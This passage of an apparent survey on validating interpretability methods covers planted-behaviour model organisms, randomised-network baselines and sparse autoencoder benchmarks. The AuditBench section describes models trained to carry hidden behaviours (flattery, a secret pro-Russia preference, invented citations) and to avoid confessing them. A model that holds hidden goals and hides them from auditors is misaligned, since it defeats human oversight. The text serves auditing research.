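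Activation oracles led to the correct behaviour 41.1 percent of the time on trained models and 16.3 percent of the time on students of trained models. Among the students, the rate was 5.6 percent for those with DPO teachers, 21.7 percent for those whose teachers were trained on documents, and 28.9 percent for those whose teachers were trained on transcripts. The prompts had nothing to do with the behaviours, so the oracles couldn't have succeeded just by reconstructing the text.

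The team suggests that the original fine-tuning data have an unnatural style that leaves a trace, and that students avoid it because they learn from the teacher's ordinary answers. Distillation alone may not be enough, because students of teachers that were only given instructions scored relatively high. But some of those students also showed the behaviour on unrelated prompts or revealed it in their ordinary answers, so the comparison is unreliable.

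Mixing in unrelated data had worked for Minder and colleagues, but it had no consistent effect here. Across eight comparisons on OLMo with activation oracles, the score fell substantially in two, rose substantially in two and changed little in four. Logit lens scores that were above the noise did tend to fall.

The results probably differ partly because Szablewski and colleagues restored the behaviour to full strength after diluting the data, while Minder and colleagues kept the number of fine-tuning documents fixed. The methods and models also differed, and about 36 percent of the dataset that Szablewski and colleagues used for most of their mixing consisted of duplicates. A benchmark builder can't assume that a mixed model is a harder or more realistic test, although the new result doesn't show that mixing never helps.

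### Pando: can a method beat ten examples?

Matching behaviour doesn't show whether an interpretability method adds anything to what an auditor could learn by talking to the model. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark to test this. They trained 720 copies of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten pieces of information. Each copy followed a randomly drawn decision tree that used one to four of those pieces. With a simple tree, the model might answer yes whenever the car has more than 200 horsepower.

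An agent saw ten cases with the model's decisions, wrote down a rule, and used it to predict the decisions in 90 more cases. In the sample-only baseline, the agent had only the ten cases and their decisions, while in each of the other conditions it also had one tool's output for those cases.

Zhong and colleagues also varied whether and how the models explained their decisions. One third of the models learned to give the true reason for each decision, one third learned no explanation, and one third learned to give a false reason that involved none of the information they used. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions.

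| Information besides the ten cases | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (sample-only) | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's stated reason | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| None, but the program assumes a decision tree | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

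When the model gave its true reason, asking the model worked better than any tool. When it didn't, only the gradient-based tools consistently beat the sample-only baseline. The plain gradient measures how much a small change in each piece of information would shift the model towards yes or no, and RelP is a refined version of it.

The last row shows a simple program that finds decision trees consistent with the ten cases and lets them vote. It uses neither a language model nor the network's internals, and it did about as well as the gradient. RelP scored 2.6, 3.1 and 0.2 percentage points higher than the program, with margins of error of about two points on each score. The program has an unfair advantage because it assumes the right kind of rule, which a real auditor wouldn't know. Still, a good guess about the form of the answer is enough to match much of RelP's lead over the sample-only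 baseline.

However, whether the model's rule used a piece of information explained about 56 percent of the variation in RelP's scores, compared with about 2 percent for the logit lens. The logit lens scores depended mostly on which piece of information was being scored, regardless of its role in the decision.

### Fine-tuning that damages the model

The training recipe may also have affected Pando's results. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that the released models had lost some of their general ability to chat, and that their written reasoning was easy to tell apart from the original model's. Retraining 80 of the models with DPO on the same decision rules undid much of the damage. The logit lens tended to improve most on the models whose general abilities recovered most, so its poor results in Pando may be partly due to how Zhong and colleagues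 trained the models.

Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in 19 of the models from the seven-recipe experiment, where logit lens scores had a rank correlation of 0.76 with scores on a general knowledge test. This suggests that a recipe can raise a method's score by leaving an obvious trace, or lower it by disrupting the activations that the method relies on. However, there were too few models and recipes to show that the damage caused the low scores.

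They recommend DPO over ordinary fine-tuning and advise against routinely mixing in chat data, whereas Minder and colleagues had recommended adding as much unrelated data as possible. They also suggest averaging the weights of the fine-tuned and original models. Averaging keeps more of the original model's abilities, but too much removes the planted behaviour.

### AuditBench: larger models that don't confess

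Sheshadri and colleagues also found large differences between recipes in a much larger model, with 70 billion parameters. Their benchmark, AuditBench, contains 56 versions of this model covering 14 behaviours, including flattery, a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and invented citations. They planted each behaviour by training on either transcripts or documents. They then trained the models not to confess, either by having them imitate answers that revealed nothing or with a method called KTO, which also penalises confessions.

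A language model agent investigated each model 16 times with each tool and could make ten guesses per attempt. The table shows how the agent's success rate changed on average when it could use an interpretability tool as well as chat.

| How the behaviour was planted | Trained by imitation not to confess | Trained with KTO not to confess |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | +6.7 points | −3.5 points |
| Transcripts | Less than 1 point | −3.8 points |

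These tools helped with the document models trained by imitation but got in the way with those trained with KTO, so a laboratory that tested only one set would have reached a conclusion that didn't hold for the other. A noisy tool can get in the way by sending the agent after false leads when it could be asking useful questions. In other cases, a sparse autoencoder found features that were clearly related to the behaviour, but the agent failed to infer the right hypothesis from them. The scores therefore depend on the agent as well as the tool.

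The training recipe also affected the scores of methods that didn't use the model's internals. The best one overall had the model continue many different pieces of raw text. It found the behaviour in more than 80 percent of attempts on models trained on documents, which are themselves raw text, but gave much smaller gains on models trained on chats.

AuditBench didn't match the strength of the behaviours across recipes, so some of these differences may reflect how often a behaviour appeared. The seven-recipe experiment did match it, but only in models of about 1 billion parameters with harmless behaviours. Each study avoids the other's weakness, so the effect of the recipe is hard to dismiss entirely.

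### No natural case to compare with

A low score doesn't show that a recipe is realistic. The integrated recipe is somewhat realistic, because the behaviour arrives in a small part of a large and varied dataset, as an accidental one might. But Szablewski and colleagues still inserted it on purpose, and in only one stage of training. They expect behaviours acquired earlier to be harder to detect, but they haven't tested this. There is less reason to think distilled students are realistic. They are cheap to make and difficult to test on, but that difficulty may have nothing to do with how real models acquire unwanted behaviours.

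None of these studies includes a behaviour that arose without being planted and was confirmed by other means. Without such cases, nobody can check which recipe gives scores closest to those on a frontier model. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each method on models built with several recipes and base models, with the strength of the behaviour matched and reported. That would show how much a method's score varies, but its score on a frontier model could still fall outside that range.

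## Randomised neural networks as a test for false explanations

Model organisms show whether a method can find a behaviour that researchers planted. Researchers also need to know whether it produces findings when there is nothing to find. To check this, they replace a trained network's weights with random numbers, which removes everything it learned, and repeat the analysis. If the explanations look just as good as before, their apparent quality is poor evidence about what the trained network learned. Scans of people at rest served a similar purpose in brain imaging, but a randomised network is much cheaper to make, and researchers know exactly what they removed from it.

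### Saliency maps that ignored the network

A saliency map highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered most to a network's decision about an image. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested several methods for making these maps. They randomised the layers of trained image classifiers one by one, from output to input, and recomputed the maps at each step.

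The maps from two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, did not change even when every layer was random. The maps from GradCAM and from the plain gradient, which measures how much a small change in each pixel would affect the output, did change. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible after several groups of layers had become random, but the signs, which show whether a pixel counts for or against the answer, no longer matched the original map. This method in effect multiplies the gradient by the image, so the bird stays visible whatever the gradient is.

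An ordinary edge detector, which doesn't use a neural network, produced pictures strikingly similar to some of the saliency maps, so looking at the maps would not have revealed the problem.

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argued that some failures on the test may be artifacts of the chosen tasks. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) pointed out that a method that returns new random pixels every time passes easily, because the test rewards maps that change a lot. They also showed that some similarity is legitimate when only the upper layers are random. For example, if the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no faithful map should highlight the lake, either before or after the upper layers are randomised.

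That second point is no defence of Guided Backpropagation, whose maps stayed the same when all the layers were random. But when Binder and colleagues blurred parts of images and checked whether the classifier's output changed as the maps implied, Guided Backpropagation clearly beat the plain gradient. So a failed randomisation test is a good reason not to use a method for studying what a network learned, but the test is a poor way to rank methods.

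### Sparse autoencoders trained on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the same idea to sparse autoencoders. They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained autoencoders on five versions of each:

- the normal trained model
- a model with all its weights randomised, keeping the mean and variance of each original weight matrix
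- the same, but with the original embeddings, the vectors that represent each token (a word or part of a word) at the input and output
- the model as it was before training began
- a control, in which the trained model received a new random vector every time a token occurred, so the same word never looked the same twice

They sampled 100 features (directions in the dictionary) from each autoencoder. A language model read passages in which a feature was active and wrote a description of the feature. The model then received passages with certain words marked and used the description to judge whether those words had activated the feature. The score is the AUC, so random guessing gets 0.5.

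In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored close to 0.5. On measures of how well the autoencoders reconstructed the activations, the trained and randomised models were also much closer to each other than to the control. The description scores separated trained from randomised models better in the smallest Pythia models, and an earlier study had found a clear difference in single-layer transformers.

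The features differed more between the trained and untrained models than their scores did. In the untrained model, one feature responded to the word "trainers" and another to "papers". A feature that responds to a single word is easy to describe, so it scores well. In the trained model, one feature responded to "Development" and "Authority" in passages about economic growth.

The standard score did not show this difference, but Heap and colleagues detected it with a fairly simple measure, entropy, which is zero if a feature responds to one token and 3 bits if it responds equally to eight. Entropy rose in the later layers of trained models, while in randomised models it was generally lower and did not show the same rise. Only the trained models had features that responded to many different tokens and were still easy to describe.

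A random network may contain describable features because it preserves sparse structure already in its inputs. Suppose the input activations are x = Dz, where z is a list of numbers that are mostly zero and D holds the direction for each number. A random layer that multiplies x by a matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. This changes the directions but not z, so an autoencoder may still be able to recover z. Real layers aren't purely linear, and in small experiments, random networks also seemed to make their inputs sparser. Heap and colleagues could not determine which effect mattered more in the language models.

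They don't conclude that sparse autoencoders find nothing in trained models. They cite work on chess in which autoencoders extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones. Random networks may do unusually well on text because many concepts in language are rare or tied to single tokens, which useful chess concepts need not be.

### Random autoencoders on a trained model

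In a follow-up, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model intact and randomised parts of the autoencoder. They worked mainly with Gemma 2, a model with about 2 billion parameters. An autoencoder's encoder determines which features are active, and its decoder stores the direction that each feature adds. In two baselines, they froze either the encoder or the decoder at random values and trained the rest. In the third, the "soft-frozen" baseline, they let the decoder directions move but kept each one's cosine similarity with its random starting point at 0.8 or above.

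The soft-frozen version performed very close to normal training. Its descriptions were 88 percent accurate, against 90 percent for normal training, and in one comparison it explained 79 percent of the variance in activations, against 85 percent. It did at least as well at editing facts, such as making the model place Paris in Japan without changing which language it gives for Paris.

This baseline is only partly random, though, because a cosine similarity of 0.8 leaves 36 percent of a direction's squared length free to be learned. With a fully frozen encoder or decoder, explained variance fell to about 60 percent, and editing scores were around 0.6 instead of 0.73. Those two measures therefore detect some of what training adds.

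The result for probing is harder to dismiss. Korznikov and colleagues picked the single feature that best matched a concept, such as the sentiment of a review, and used it to classify texts. At one setting, the version with a fully frozen decoder and the normally trained version both reached 70 percent accuracy. The researchers suggest that for almost any concept, some of the 73,728 features will match it by chance.

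Korznikov and colleagues also made synthetic activations from 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others. Three of the four types of autoencoder recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the directions, nearly all of them common ones, while explaining about 71 percent of the variance. The fourth recovered 43 percent. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right directions. They present their results as a criticism of how people evaluate sparse autoencoders, not as a rejection of the autoencoders themselves.

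### A random BERT and 300 sentences from film reviews

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, is named after the salmon in the brain scanner and includes a similar demonstration. The researchers gave 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews to a copy of BERT, an older language model, with random weights. At every layer, they averaged the activations over each sentence and extracted the principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most. Several components correlated with whether the review was positive, with p-values below 0.05. A probe trained on the same activations also predicted sentiment better than chance.

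These two results are misleading for different reasons. The correlations repeat the mistake in the salmon analysis, and according to the paper, a correction for multiple comparisons should remove them. The same correction would not remove a probe's success when the information is really there. Even a random network gives each word its own fixed vector, so the average of these vectors still reflects which words a sentence contains, and "terrible" is a good clue to a bad review. It would be a mistake to conclude from the probe's success that the network had learned to work out sentiment.

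The paper distinguishes four ways in which an explanation can fail:

- Estimation error: the result depends on chance, for instance on the sample of texts or the random seed. Uncorrected multiple comparisons belong here.
- Misspecification: even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the network badly, as when researchers look for a straight-line relationship and the real one is curved.
- Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
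- Mismatch between measure and claim: researchers measure one thing, such as whether a probe can read sentiment, and claim another, such as that the network computes it.

Ordinary statistics can handle the estimation error. Comparison with random networks helps with much of the mismatch.

### Comparing a probe with 100 random networks

To make that comparison, researchers run the same method on the trained network and on B randomised copies, and calculate

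p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high as the trained network) / (B + 1).

If three of 100 copies do at least as well, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty copies are just enough to get below the usual threshold of 0.05, because the smallest possible p-value is then 1/21, or about 0.048.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this test to three kinds of probe, with 100 random copies each. Sentiment probes on the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but they were not significantly better than probes on random copies at any layer. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only probes on the middle layers beat those on the random networks, and by a much smaller margin than they beat a simple baseline.

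The last probe used a small Pythia model to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The random copies kept the trained embeddings, which alone let the probe explain about 45 percent of the variation. Random layers reduced this to about 38 percent by the last layer, while the trained layers raised it slightly. The probe did clearly better on the final trained layers than on the random ones, so the model's layers had learned something about geography, but most of the information the probe could read was already in the embeddings.

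Despite the sentiment result, BERT may have learned something about sentiment. Its advantage over the random copies grew in later layers, and a test on 1,000 averaged sentences could easily miss a modest effect. Testing every layer also brings back the problem of multiple comparisons. With BERT's 12 layers, a Bonferroni correction requires a p-value of at most about 0.004, which can't be reached with fewer than 239 random copies.

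### Several correct circuits in one network

Passing a comparison with random networks doesn't show which of several good explanations is right, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes this as the deeper problem. Its smallest example is a network with one input, X, which is 0 or 1. Two internal components, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. A circuit is usually tested by disabling every component outside it, which here means setting those components to zero.

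| | Output with everything outside set to zero | Output if X is 0 and A is forced to 1 | Output if X is 0 and B is forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | X | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with only A | X | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with only B | X | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with both | X | 1 | 1 |

All three circuits pass the usual test. Choosing the smallest one doesn't help, because A and B are interchangeable. Forcing each component to 1 identifies the circuit that contains both A and B, but here the researchers already knew which components to force.

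Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, searched a trained network small enough to check exhaustively. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. They also found an average of 535.8 ways per circuit to interpret its neurons as logic gates, or about 45,500 in total. Different interpretations can use different intermediate steps. For example, one could describe XOR as "either input but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

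They also reversed the order, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching for neurons that behaved like their intermediate steps. To test each match, they swapped in activations from other inputs and checked that the output changed as it would in the algorithm, which is a stricter test than disabling components. They still found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but adding gates beyond about four did not reduce it further. Interpretations count as separate if they differ in any neuron or gate, so many may be close variants. The networks are tiny, and Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may be different, but they want anyone who believes this to show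 why the problem would go away.

This makes it hard to speak of a single ground truth for a network, as one can for most folded proteins. If several circuits pass every available test, a benchmark that lists only one of them will mark a method wrong for finding another. Builders of testbeds can reduce the problem by training away alternatives, as InterpBench did by penalising influence from outside the intended circuit. But ordinary networks contain backup pathways, so disabling an apparently important component sometimes changes nothing. A method that does well where there is only one answer may choose arbitrarily among many on an ordinary network.

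How much this matters depends on the purpose. People who want to predict or control a network can use any explanation that lets them do so reliably, much as physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but predict the same results. Finding out which algorithm the network really uses requires evidence that rules out the alternatives. Without such evidence, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting every explanation that fits.

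### What to randomise

A positive result on a random network isn't necessarily false, because such a network still preserves much of the structure of its input. Heap and colleagues note that their autoencoders may have described that structure correctly. But the result undermines any claim that the structure came from training. Passing the test doesn't prove much, because a probe can score higher on the trained network than on every random one by decoding information that the trained network never uses. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls removing such false findings "a low bar".

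The paper therefore lists several alternatives to randomising all the weights. Each preserves something different, so each tests a different claim.

| Change | What it preserves | What a worse score would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Randomise one block of layers | The rest of the network | The finding depends on what that block learned |
| Rotate the activations at random | All distances and angles between them | The finding depends on individual neurons |
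| Use a partly trained copy | What the network learned early on | The finding depends on later training |
| Shuffle the labels | The network and its inputs | The activations really are related to the labels |

A random rotation is a suitable test of the claim that one particular neuron represents a concept, but it would be useless for checking an ordinary linear probe, because the probe can learn the rotated direction.

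Even two fully random networks can produce different test results. In Heap and colleagues' larger models, randomised versions that kept the scale of the trained weights resembled the trained model more closely than the untrained model did. A method might therefore look much better against one random network than against another, for reasons unrelated to what the trained model learned.

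## What the cases share, and where the same errors can occur in interpretability testbeds

The tests that misled researchers in causal discovery, medical imaging, genomics and brain imaging went wrong in seven ways, often several at once. Each has a counterpart in tests of interpretability methods. The table labels a problem "documented" if researchers have observed it in an interpretability testbed or measure, and "plausible" if it could occur there but direct evidence is lacking. A documented problem doesn't by itself make any published conclusion false.

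| Error | Case in another science | Counterpart in interpretability | Evidence | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator and method share assumptions | Image reconstruction tested on data from its own forward model | Sparse autoencoders tested on sums of a few directions | Documented | Generate data that break the assumption |
| An unintended cue solves the task | Variance that gave away the causal order, as sortnregress showed | Traces that narrow fine-tuning leaves on unrelated text | Documented | Run a shortcut baseline |
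| The reference answer has passed through the same processing as the output | MRI references made from compressed images | A circuit of autoencoder features checked against a network that runs on the autoencoder's reconstructions | Plausible | Score against the original network |
| Real complexity is missing | Simulated cell types that were too easy to tell apart | One-task networks with too few features for superposition | Documented | Add one property at a time and see whether the ranking changes |
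| The null is wrong | Brain-imaging software that assumed the wrong shape of noise | Random baselines that get stronger or weaker with the choice of random numbers | Documented | Use several nulls, including the strongest |
| A repair brings a new artifact | Rescaled causal simulators that reversed the old pattern | Very small gradients in networks trained to a known circuit | Gradients documented, effect on scores plausible | Compare with the old testbed and with ordinary networks |
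| Authors grade their own method | RNA-sequencing teams whose tests favoured their own tools | A new autoencoder tested on data with the properties it was built to handle | Practice documented, bias plausible | Let outsiders choose the data and do the scoring |

### Networks built to follow a known algorithm

Compiled transformers have the most certain ground truth of any interpretability testbed, but also the least natural weights. Unlike ordinary training, the Tracr compiler keeps a program's variables separate. It gives each variable its own dimensions in the network's activations, then sets the weights so that each component reads and writes only the variables it needs, with all other weights at zero.

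A method might therefore find the circuit in a compiled network simply by listing every component with non-zero weights. Tracr's developers tried compressing the activations to make the networks more realistic, but Gupta and colleagues point out that components that were entirely zero stayed that way.

Gupta and colleagues trained the InterpBench networks, swapping in activations from other inputs during training to make each network follow its intended algorithm. For one task, they compared the same weight matrix in a compiled network, an InterpBench network and a naturally trained one. The InterpBench weights were distributed much more like the natural ones than the compiled weights were.

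These swaps alone don't guarantee a correct ground truth. Suppose a network is meant to compute 3x + 2 and does so by summing the outputs of three components, only the first of which belongs to the intended circuit. The components output 3x + 2, x and −x. The sum is always right, and swapping the first component's activation has exactly the effect the algorithm predicts. But swapping only the second component's activation also changes the answer, so a method that reported this component would lose points for a correct finding. InterpBench's stricter training penalises changes in the answer caused by swapping components outside the intended circuit.

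A component outside the circuit can still contribute a constant. If the first component outputs 3x − 3, the second always outputs 5 and the third outputs 0, no swap will reveal the constant, but setting the second component to zero will make every answer wrong by 5. Gupta and colleagues found that some components outside the circuit mattered when set to zero but not when replaced with their average activation. Either the circuits aren't entirely correct or, as many researchers believe, setting components to zero is an unreliable test.

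The small gradients are a more serious concern. Gupta and colleagues think they may arise because training continues until the network passes every swap test on the validation data. Some circuit-finding methods estimate a component's importance from its gradient, which measures the effect of a tiny change. When a network gives one answer nearly all the probability, a tiny change has almost no effect, even if swapping in a different activation would reverse the answer. ACDC swaps activations directly, so it avoids this problem. Its clearly better results than subnetwork probing on InterpBench may partly be an artifact of how the researchers trained the networks.

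Two other results fit this explanation. Attribution patching, which uses plain gradients, did poorly on InterpBench. A version that averages the gradient along a path between two activations captures larger changes, and its results were statistically indistinguishable from ACDC's.

The stricter training may also have created a shortcut. It pushes the activations of components outside the circuit to stay constant on the task's inputs, so ranking components by how much their activations vary might reveal much of the circuit. This is a conjecture, but running the baseline would take little compute.

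The InterpBench networks each perform only one task, and they have so few features that Gupta and colleagues didn't test sparse autoencoders on them. The researchers see passing the benchmark as a minimum requirement, since a method that can't find a circuit in these networks won't give faithful results on a leading language model. This reasoning is less convincing for gradient-based methods, which might do better on a network with ordinary gradients.

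### Autoencoders tested on their own assumption

A sparse autoencoder reconstructs an activation as

f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + b,

where each w is a learned direction, b is a constant, and nearly all the numbers f are zero. Synthetic tests usually generate activations with the same formula, using directions that the tester has chosen. The data then satisfy exactly what the autoencoder assumes about real networks. As with the inverse crime in imaging, a good score can't show that the assumption is true of a language model.

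*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is the most detailed test of this kind. It has 16,384 directions in a 768-dimensional space, and about 34 directions are active at a time. Some are active much more often than others. Two thirds of the directions form trees, in which a specific concept can be active only if its more general parent is, as "golden retriever" requires "dog". The autoencoders learn only 4,096 directions, to match those trained on real language models, which probably also have fewer directions than the model has concepts.

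Chanin and Garriga-Alonso defend the shared assumption by treating the benchmark as a lower bound. They argue that an autoencoder that fails when its central assumption is true by construction is unlikely to work on a language model. None of the five autoencoder types they tested recovered the directions perfectly. The best averaged an F1 score of about 0.88 for activating at the right times, while supervised probes reached 0.974 on the same data.

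This is a reasonable use of the benchmark, but it works only if the synthetic data aren't harder than real activations in some other way. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a language model has, how strongly they are correlated or how much they overlap. If the benchmark's settings for these properties are wrong, an autoencoder that would have worked on a real model could fail the test.

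The simulator's settings can also determine which autoencoder looks good. Korznikov and colleagues ran a version of their synthetic test in which all 3,200 directions were equally common and an average of 20 were active per input. An autoencoder called TopK, which uses a fixed number of directions for each input (here 20), recovered 99.9 percent of them. BatchTopK, which fixes only the average number across a batch of inputs, recovered three of the 3,200. When they made some directions much more common than others, TopK's recovery fell to 43 percent.

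TopK can also do badly when its assumption is wrong. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) used synthetic data with five clusters, each standing for a concept. The clusters needed between 6 and 126 dimensions to describe. TopK explained 80 percent of the variation within a cluster only when its fixed number was larger than the cluster's dimension. A fixed number large enough for the most complex concept would be far too large for the simplest.

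In another of their experiments, a straight line couldn't separate some clusters from the rest. Two common autoencoders, ReLU and JumpReLU, had perfect F1 scores on a separable cluster but never scored above 0.5 on an inseparable one. Real models may also contain concepts that a straight line can't separate. For example, Hindupur and colleagues cite work showing that language models represent the days of the week in a circle.

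### Do synthetic scores agree with scores on language models?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso list five findings from language models that also appear in their synthetic data. The most informative concerns Matryoshka autoencoders, which must reconstruct activations from the first part of their dictionary alone as well as from the whole. In the synthetic data, they recover the true directions best but reconstruct activations relatively poorly. On language models, they also score well on interpretability tasks but reconstruct activations poorly. Matching Pursuit, which picks directions one at a time, shows the opposite pattern in both settings.

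The synthetic data also suggest a reason for the second pattern. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso squeezed the same directions into fewer dimensions, so that they overlapped more, Matching Pursuit reconstructed the activations better but recovered the true directions less well. It seems to use accidental overlaps between directions to improve its reconstructions. Nobody could have measured how well it recovered the true directions in a language model, because those directions are unknown.

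The ranking is less stable than these encouraging matches suggest. Korznikov and colleagues ran four types of autoencoder on the same benchmark with their own settings. They scored recovery as the average cosine similarity between each true direction and the nearest learned one.

| Autoencoder | Recovery, 20 active directions | Recovery, 100 active directions |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.644 | 0.825 |
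| JumpReLU | 0.441 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.322 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.309 | 0.375 |

Matryoshka came last here, below JumpReLU and BatchTopK, but it had beaten both in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiments, where it was the best. TopK's first place doesn't contradict their results, because they hadn't tested it. The two teams used different training settings and measures of recovery. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had noticed that Matryoshka did worse when few directions were active, because some of its learned directions stopped being used. That might explain the result at 20 but probably not the one at 100.

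Researchers also need reliable scores on language models to compare synthetic rankings with rankings on language models. SAEBench, the usual set of tests, relies on indirect measures because the true features of language models are unknown. Chanin (2026) checked some of these measures in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, using 35 autoencoders trained on synthetic data, where the true features are known.

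Sparse probing, which tests whether a few learned directions are enough to detect a concept, did fairly well. Its rank correlation with true recovery was between 0.48 and 0.87 for concepts that the autoencoders could be expected to cover. But it was less useful for distinguishing between good autoencoders. At one standard setting, nearly all of them scored above 99 percent on the simplest tasks, although their true recovery ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

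Another measure, spurious correlation removal, starts with a deliberately biased classifier, for instance one trained on data in which all the doctors are men. Researchers switch off the autoencoder's directions for gender and see how much of the bias disappears. Chanin also scored a perfect "autoencoder" that was given the true directions and their exact activity. It came out below 11 of the 35 trained ones. The measure's correlation with true recovery ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 when he varied the simulator, so a single synthetic test could have made it look either excellent or useless. (He ran each variant only once, so chance explains some of that range.)

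This evidence is partly circular. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite agreement with SAEBench as a sign that their synthetic data are realistic, and Chanin uses the synthetic data to judge SAEBench, so both could be wrong in the same way. But Chanin also found problems that don't depend on the synthetic data. On a real Gemma model, scores on spurious correlation removal and a related measure, targeted probe perturbation, often got worse as training continued. If those scores were accurate, training would be making the autoencoder worse. Chanin helped create SAEBench, so he had no obvious reason to make it look bad.

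Even the better measures are unreliable for small differences. Chanin trained four similar Matryoshka variants three times each on Gemma, and only 7 of 34 measures clearly separated the variants. On several others, a different variant scored best in each repetition. When the ranking on a language model is mostly noise, it can't confirm or refute a synthetic ranking.

The evidence is thinner for circuits. *MIB* (2025), a shared benchmark that tests methods on language models, found that the best circuit-finding methods were those based on attribution and those that learn which components to mask. But on InterpBench, ACDC beat plain attribution patching and subnetwork probing, which learns masks. These results may not conflict, because attribution with averaged gradients did well on InterpBench and the benchmarks measure different things. InterpBench measures whether a method found the known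 circuit, while *MIB* measures how well the circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, which several different circuits could do equally well.

The synthetic tests have reproduced some broad patterns from language models. None of these results shows that researchers can use the tests to choose between similar methods or to predict how well a method will do on a language model.

### References, nulls and judges

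The MRI data crimes have no documented equivalent in interpretability, but one could arise. Suppose researchers replace a network's activations with an autoencoder's reconstructions and look for a circuit among the autoencoder's features. They then test whether the circuit reproduces the behaviour of the network running on those reconstructions. If the autoencoder explains 85 percent of the variance, the other 15 percent is missing from both the circuit and the network it is compared with, so omitting it does not lower the circuit's score. To find out what was lost, they would have to compare the circuit with the original network.

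Automated descriptions of features carry a similar risk. Korznikov and colleagues used the same language model, GPT-4o-mini, both to describe features and to test the descriptions. If the model makes the same error about a text both times, a poor description may get a good score. A different model or a human could evaluate a sample of the descriptions to check for this.

Problems with nulls are better documented. For example, the strength of Korznikov and colleagues' random baselines depended heavily on whether the researchers drew the random directions uniformly or to match the overall pattern of variation in the model's activations. The table shows the share of variance that the BatchTopK versions explained in a middle layer of Gemma 2.

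| Autoencoder | Uniform random directions | Random directions matched to the activations |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder frozen at random values | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| Encoder frozen at random values | 0.48 | 0.11 |

The normally trained autoencoder explained 0.85 of the variance. That looks like a great success compared with the matched random encoder, but the uniform one explained more than half as much. Korznikov and colleagues recommend matched values for the frozen decoder and uniform values for the frozen encoder, because these gave the stronger baselines here.

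They also tested whether training made a statistically significant difference. It did in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, in 21 of 30 for sparse probing, and in 20 of 30 for editing facts. So training usually helps on these tasks, even where the gap is small.

Authors who test their own method often have good reasons for the data they choose, which makes any bias hard to spot. Hindupur and colleagues designed an autoencoder called SpaDE to handle concepts of different dimensions and concepts that no straight line can separate. They then compared it with older autoencoders on synthetic data that had these two properties, and SpaDE performed best. This shows that the design works as intended, but not that it is needed for real networks. They also tested it on a small language model trained on an artificial grammar and on a real vision model, where its features again matched the categories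 best. They don't claim that SpaDE is best in general, and they note that it itself assumes that distance separates concepts.

In shared contests, people other than a method's developers do part of the grading. In the BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task, which Arad and colleagues describe, teams submitted circuits or importance scores for *MIB*'s tasks and the organisers scored them. Combining several methods worked especially well, as did filtering out components whose contribution was unstable. The choice of tasks and measures still matters, and *MIB* calls a benchmark a claim about what a field should consider important.

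### A shortcut baseline for planted behaviours

An example shows how much a shortcut baseline can change how we interpret a score. Suppose a laboratory builds 200 language models and plants one of ten behaviours in each, with 20 models per behaviour. An interpretability method has to identify the behaviour planted in each model.

The laboratory also runs two baselines. In the first, it guesses the behaviour only from the model's answers to a fixed set of questions. In the second, it also uses the words that the average activation difference on unrelated text points to. This detects the trace that narrow fine-tuning can leave, but does not examine how the model produces the behaviour. The laboratory then rebuilds all the models with a recipe that leaves a weaker trace but equally strong behaviours. All the scores below are invented.

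| | Correct, strong trace | Correct, weak trace |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 10% | 10% |
| Answers only | 30% | 30% |
| Answers and trace | 64% | 34% |
| Method A | 72% | 38% |
| Method B | 66% | 60% |

On the first set of models, method A scores 62 percentage points above guessing. The baseline that uses answers and the trace gets 54 of those points, which leaves 8 for anything else the method does.

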